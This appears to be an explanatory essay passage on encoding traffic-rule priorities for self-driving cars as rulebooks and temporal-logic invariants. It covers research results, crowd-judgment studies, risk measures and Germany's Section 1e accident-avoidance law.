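### Refining a rulebook

Censi and colleagues want regulators to set the most important priorities after a public debate, and manufacturers to fill in the rest. They prove that a manufacturer can do this in three ways without reversing any strict preference between runs:

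- **Add a priority.** If the line outranks delay, the car stays behind the cyclist. If delay outranks the line, it crosses.
- **Merge rules of equal rank.** Suppose the manufacturer gives the line and delay equal rank, then replaces them with one score, ten times the seconds across the line plus the seconds of delay. Crossing scores 40 and staying behind scores 60, so the car crosses. If the line ended after 30 seconds, it would wait.
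- **Add a rule at the bottom.** A rule about passenger comfort can then decide only between runs that tie on everything else.

The list does not include adding a rule at the top of the ranking. If a manufacturer put "avoid sharp steering" above clearance, and crossing the line required a sharp turn, squeezing past would become better than crossing.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes the usual weighted sum of costs as a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank. But under the definition above, equal rank alone leaves crossing and staying behind incomparable. The car can choose only after somebody decides how many seconds of delay count as much as one second spent across the line.

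NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that a rulebook covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would need about 200. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, so they sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups instead of ranking each pair.

### From "never violate" to "violate least"

An engineer can check the invariant "the car never crosses a solid line" against a recording of one journey. A recording isn't enough to check a rulebook, because whether the car was right to cross for four seconds depends on what else it could have done, and the recording doesn't show the alternatives. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of infeasibility, since a car has to do something even when every option is terrible.

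Part of the old guarantee survives for a rule that outranks all the others. If at least one available run keeps that rule completely, every best run keeps it too. For the cyclist, this gives a conditional invariant:

G(some available manoeuvre leaves 1.5 metres → the chosen manoeuvre leaves 1.5 metres)

The car will break a lower-ranked rule whenever doing so even slightly reduces the violation of a higher-ranked one. Choosing the least bad option doesn't excuse the driving that led to that choice, as with the car that meets ice at 100 km/h.

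### Two rankings, two crashes

Censi and colleagues tried several rulebooks on the planning software of a Renault Zoe. In one test, two vehicles appeared in the planner's data about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and couldn't avoid a collision.

When the planner had a single rule against all collisions, scored by the car's speed at impact, it swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked the rule against collisions that would be the car's fault above the rule against collisions that others cause. The planner now kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. This collision was not the car's fault, but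 the car was moving faster at impact than when it swerved.

They say that this ranking fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It captures the priority RSS gives to avoiding blame, but the rulebook still needs a definition of fault, which most of the RSS formulas provide.

In another test, which resembled the cyclist example, the car had to overtake a stationary vehicle. When clearance outranked lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When lane keeping came first, the path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle.

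### Do drivers agree with the ranking?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with human judgment. They created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios, showed people pairs of videos of a car handling the same scenario, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The 65 participants had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They made 40,560 judgments about 1,682 pairs of drives, or about 24 per pair.

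Experts had written a rulebook with 14 rules without seeing these judgments. The researchers also trained several machine-learning models on the data, using the same 14 violation scores. They measured how often each method chose the drive that the crowd as a whole preferred:

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the 1,564 pairs it could compare | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for the other 118 pairs | 78.4% |
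| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the scores) | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. The figure for participants is slightly inflated because their own votes helped determine what the crowd preferred. The rulebook with the decision tree matched the crowd's preference on 87% of the pairs where people were nearly unanimous, but on only 57% of those where they were almost evenly split.

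The overall percentages don't show how serious some of the mistakes were. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle, and 29 of 34 people thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The rulebook gave the same answer because it ranks collisions with pedestrians as the worst violation. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better option.

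The rulebook produced a different kind of error. In one drive the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people who saw this pair preferred the second drive, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because it puts staying on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of other vehicles. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule when they are below some threshold.

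The scenarios had no bicycles or traffic lights, and the other road users didn't react to the car. Participants judged what looked reasonable in a video. Their judgments are useful evidence about public expectations but can't establish that a ranking is morally right.

### Scores and risks

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for driving software with 19 formalized rules, and reports that its rules and rankings fit the *Reasonable Crowd* judgments well. It also describes two real conflicts. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle.

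The way they score a rule can change which run is best. By default, they score clearance by the worst moment of the run, so one very close pass counts for more than many slightly close ones. If they add up all the violations instead, the many slightly close passes can count for more.

The error value is a single number that measures how badly a run violates a whole rulebook. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of rules below it, so a broken rule always adds more than all the rules below it combined. In the cyclist example, squeezing past scores 4, crossing scores 1, and staying behind scores 1.

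Ranking actions by this error value can introduce priorities that nobody chose. Suppose the designer adds a rule about indicating and places it below the line rule but not below the delay rule. Crossing the line now scores 2, even if the car indicates correctly, while staying behind still scores 1. Staying behind therefore counts as the smaller error, although the designer never ranked the line rule above the delay rule.

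A planner also has to choose before it knows what other people will do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. A rule's new score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The calculation allows for other people's reactions to the car. For example, a pedestrian may be more likely to cross if the car slows down.

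Suppose crossing the line has a two-in-a-million risk of collision and staying behind has a one-in-a-million risk. If avoiding collisions has the highest priority and no threshold, the car stays behind however long the delay. With a threshold of five in a million, both manoeuvres score zero on the collision rule, so the car uses the lower-priority rules to choose between them. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting ranking of manoeuvres is still consistent, with no cycles in which each option is better than the next.

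The choice of risk measure matters too. Take a manoeuvre with a 1% chance of a collision that scores 100, and a 99% chance of no violation:

| Risk measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 1 |
| Score that the run stays within 90% of the time | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases | 10 |
| Worst case | 100 |

A designer who used the second measure would have a car that ignored this collision risk completely.

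Other recent work examines how a car can follow a ranking while driving. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines strict priorities with rules written in temporal logic, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) builds a rulebook into a real-time controller. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) models cars that can break road rules and evaluates their violations, taking exceptions into account. It leaves for later work what a car should do in situations where a human driver might decide to break a rule.

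### A ranking fixed by law

Germany has put part of a ranking into its Road Traffic Act. Section 1e covers cars that drive themselves without a driver in approved areas. Its wording appears in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill. Such a car must have an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

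- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system provides for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics).

The government's explanation lists age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of such characteristics. It relies on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. According to the explanation, the act states general principles instead of settling particular dilemmas because any list of cases would be incomplete.

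The act took effect on 28 July 2021, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). It has been tested little in practice. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, found in May 2026 that these sections still governed driverless cars but that manufacturers hadn't introduced such cars in significant numbers.

The principles come from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The transport minister appointed the commission, and Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it. The commission requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. It also prohibits distinctions based on personal features in unavoidable accidents. An earlier book, also called *Autonomes Fahren*, similarly compares choosing victims by age to choosing them by race.

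The commission went further than the act in some respects. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also said that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. Section 1e includes neither statement, so it doesn't settle whether a car may endanger one person to spare five. The commission thought that nobody could standardize a genuine choice between lives, because such a choice depends on the situation.

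The act also requires a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law, such as by crossing a solid line, to enter a "minimal-risk state", such as stopping safely. The car must then suggest manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. The government's explanation discusses a stationary obstacle on a road with a solid line. But a car behind a moving cyclist can lawfully continue at the cyclist's speed, so it presumably has to stay behind.

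### Writing the provision as formulas

Several of these duties have the form of a conditional invariant:

| Duty | Formula |
|---|---|
| Don't break traffic law to continue | G(every way to continue is unlawful → the car enters a minimal-risk state within *t* seconds) |
| Refuse dangerous instructions from the supervisor | G(the instructed manoeuvre would endanger people → the car doesn't carry it out) |
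| Put human life first | G(the chosen manoeuvre endangers life → every available manoeuvre endangers life) |

The act doesn't specify *t*, so the designer has to choose it. The formula about human life also needs a threshold for "endangers". Every manoeuvre carries some risk, so without a threshold the formula would be true whatever the car chose. Even with a threshold, if every manoeuvre endangers life, the formula allows any of them, including the most dangerous. The duty to reduce harm requires comparing how much harm each option is likely to cause, as in a rulebook.

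A rulebook that ranks blame above harm could conflict with these duties. If the less blameworthy crash would kill somebody and the more blameworthy one would only damage a car, the act gives priority to the person's life.

The ban on weighting by personal characteristics compares two runs, like the test for discrimination by a loan program. With two copies of the car's software side by side, it becomes:

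G(danger to life is unavoidable ∧ the two situations differ only in personal characteristics ∧ both copies have chosen → they have chosen the same manoeuvre)

Under the first condition, the ban applies only when the car can't avoid endangering somebody, so the car can still slow down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult.

A rule can fail this test without mentioning anyone's characteristics. Suppose a car minimizes the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, and it estimates each person's mass. A car is much heavier than a pedestrian, so a collision brings the person roughly up to the car's speed. At 10 m/s, an 80 kg adult gains about 4,000 joules and a 20 kg child about 1,000. If the car had to hit one of them, it would choose the child. Using the same mass for everybody would remove this bias.

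### Are such dilemmas too rare to matter?

Cars seldom face a choice between lives, and an engineer can usually save more people by improving the brakes than by ranking victims. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted designers to prevent such dilemmas, for example through defensive driving. It also noted in 2017 that no system had all the information needed to reliably assess an accident's consequences. Without a reliable prediction of who would survive a crash, a car has no sensible basis for choosing between victims.

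However, the software will do something in these situations even if nobody has considered them. Censi and colleagues therefore regard trolley problems as a practical matter for self-driving cars, which have a split second to solve them.

There is also a reply that doesn't depend on dilemmas at all, which is that ordinary driving already distributes risk. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist in either of two positions within its lane, with these invented risks of injury:

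| Position | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the car's passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 3 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Nearer the oncoming traffic | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

A single overtaking manoeuvre doesn't look like a dilemma, because almost certainly nobody will get hurt. But if each car in a fleet of 10,000 overtakes 1,000 cyclists a year, the fleet will injure about 30 cyclists and 10 passengers a year using the first position, and about 10 cyclists and 20 passengers using the second. Whoever programs the car's position in the lane chooses between these outcomes. ETSC's *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020) describes a report for the European Commission in which independent experts asked whether automated vehicles put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk.

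Speed involves similar choices. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a road with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. A car can increase the risk of an accident either by keeping to the limit or by keeping up with the traffic.

The German ban on weighting by personal characteristics doesn't cover these everyday choices, because it applies only when danger to life is unavoidable. The general duty to avoid and reduce harm might cover them, but it doesn't determine how much risk a car may impose on a cyclist to protect its passengers. A regulator could limit that risk, which would give another conditional invariant: G(overtaking a cyclist → estimated risk to the cyclist ≤ limit). Unlike a rule for choosing between lives, this rule would apply every time the car overtook a cyclist.
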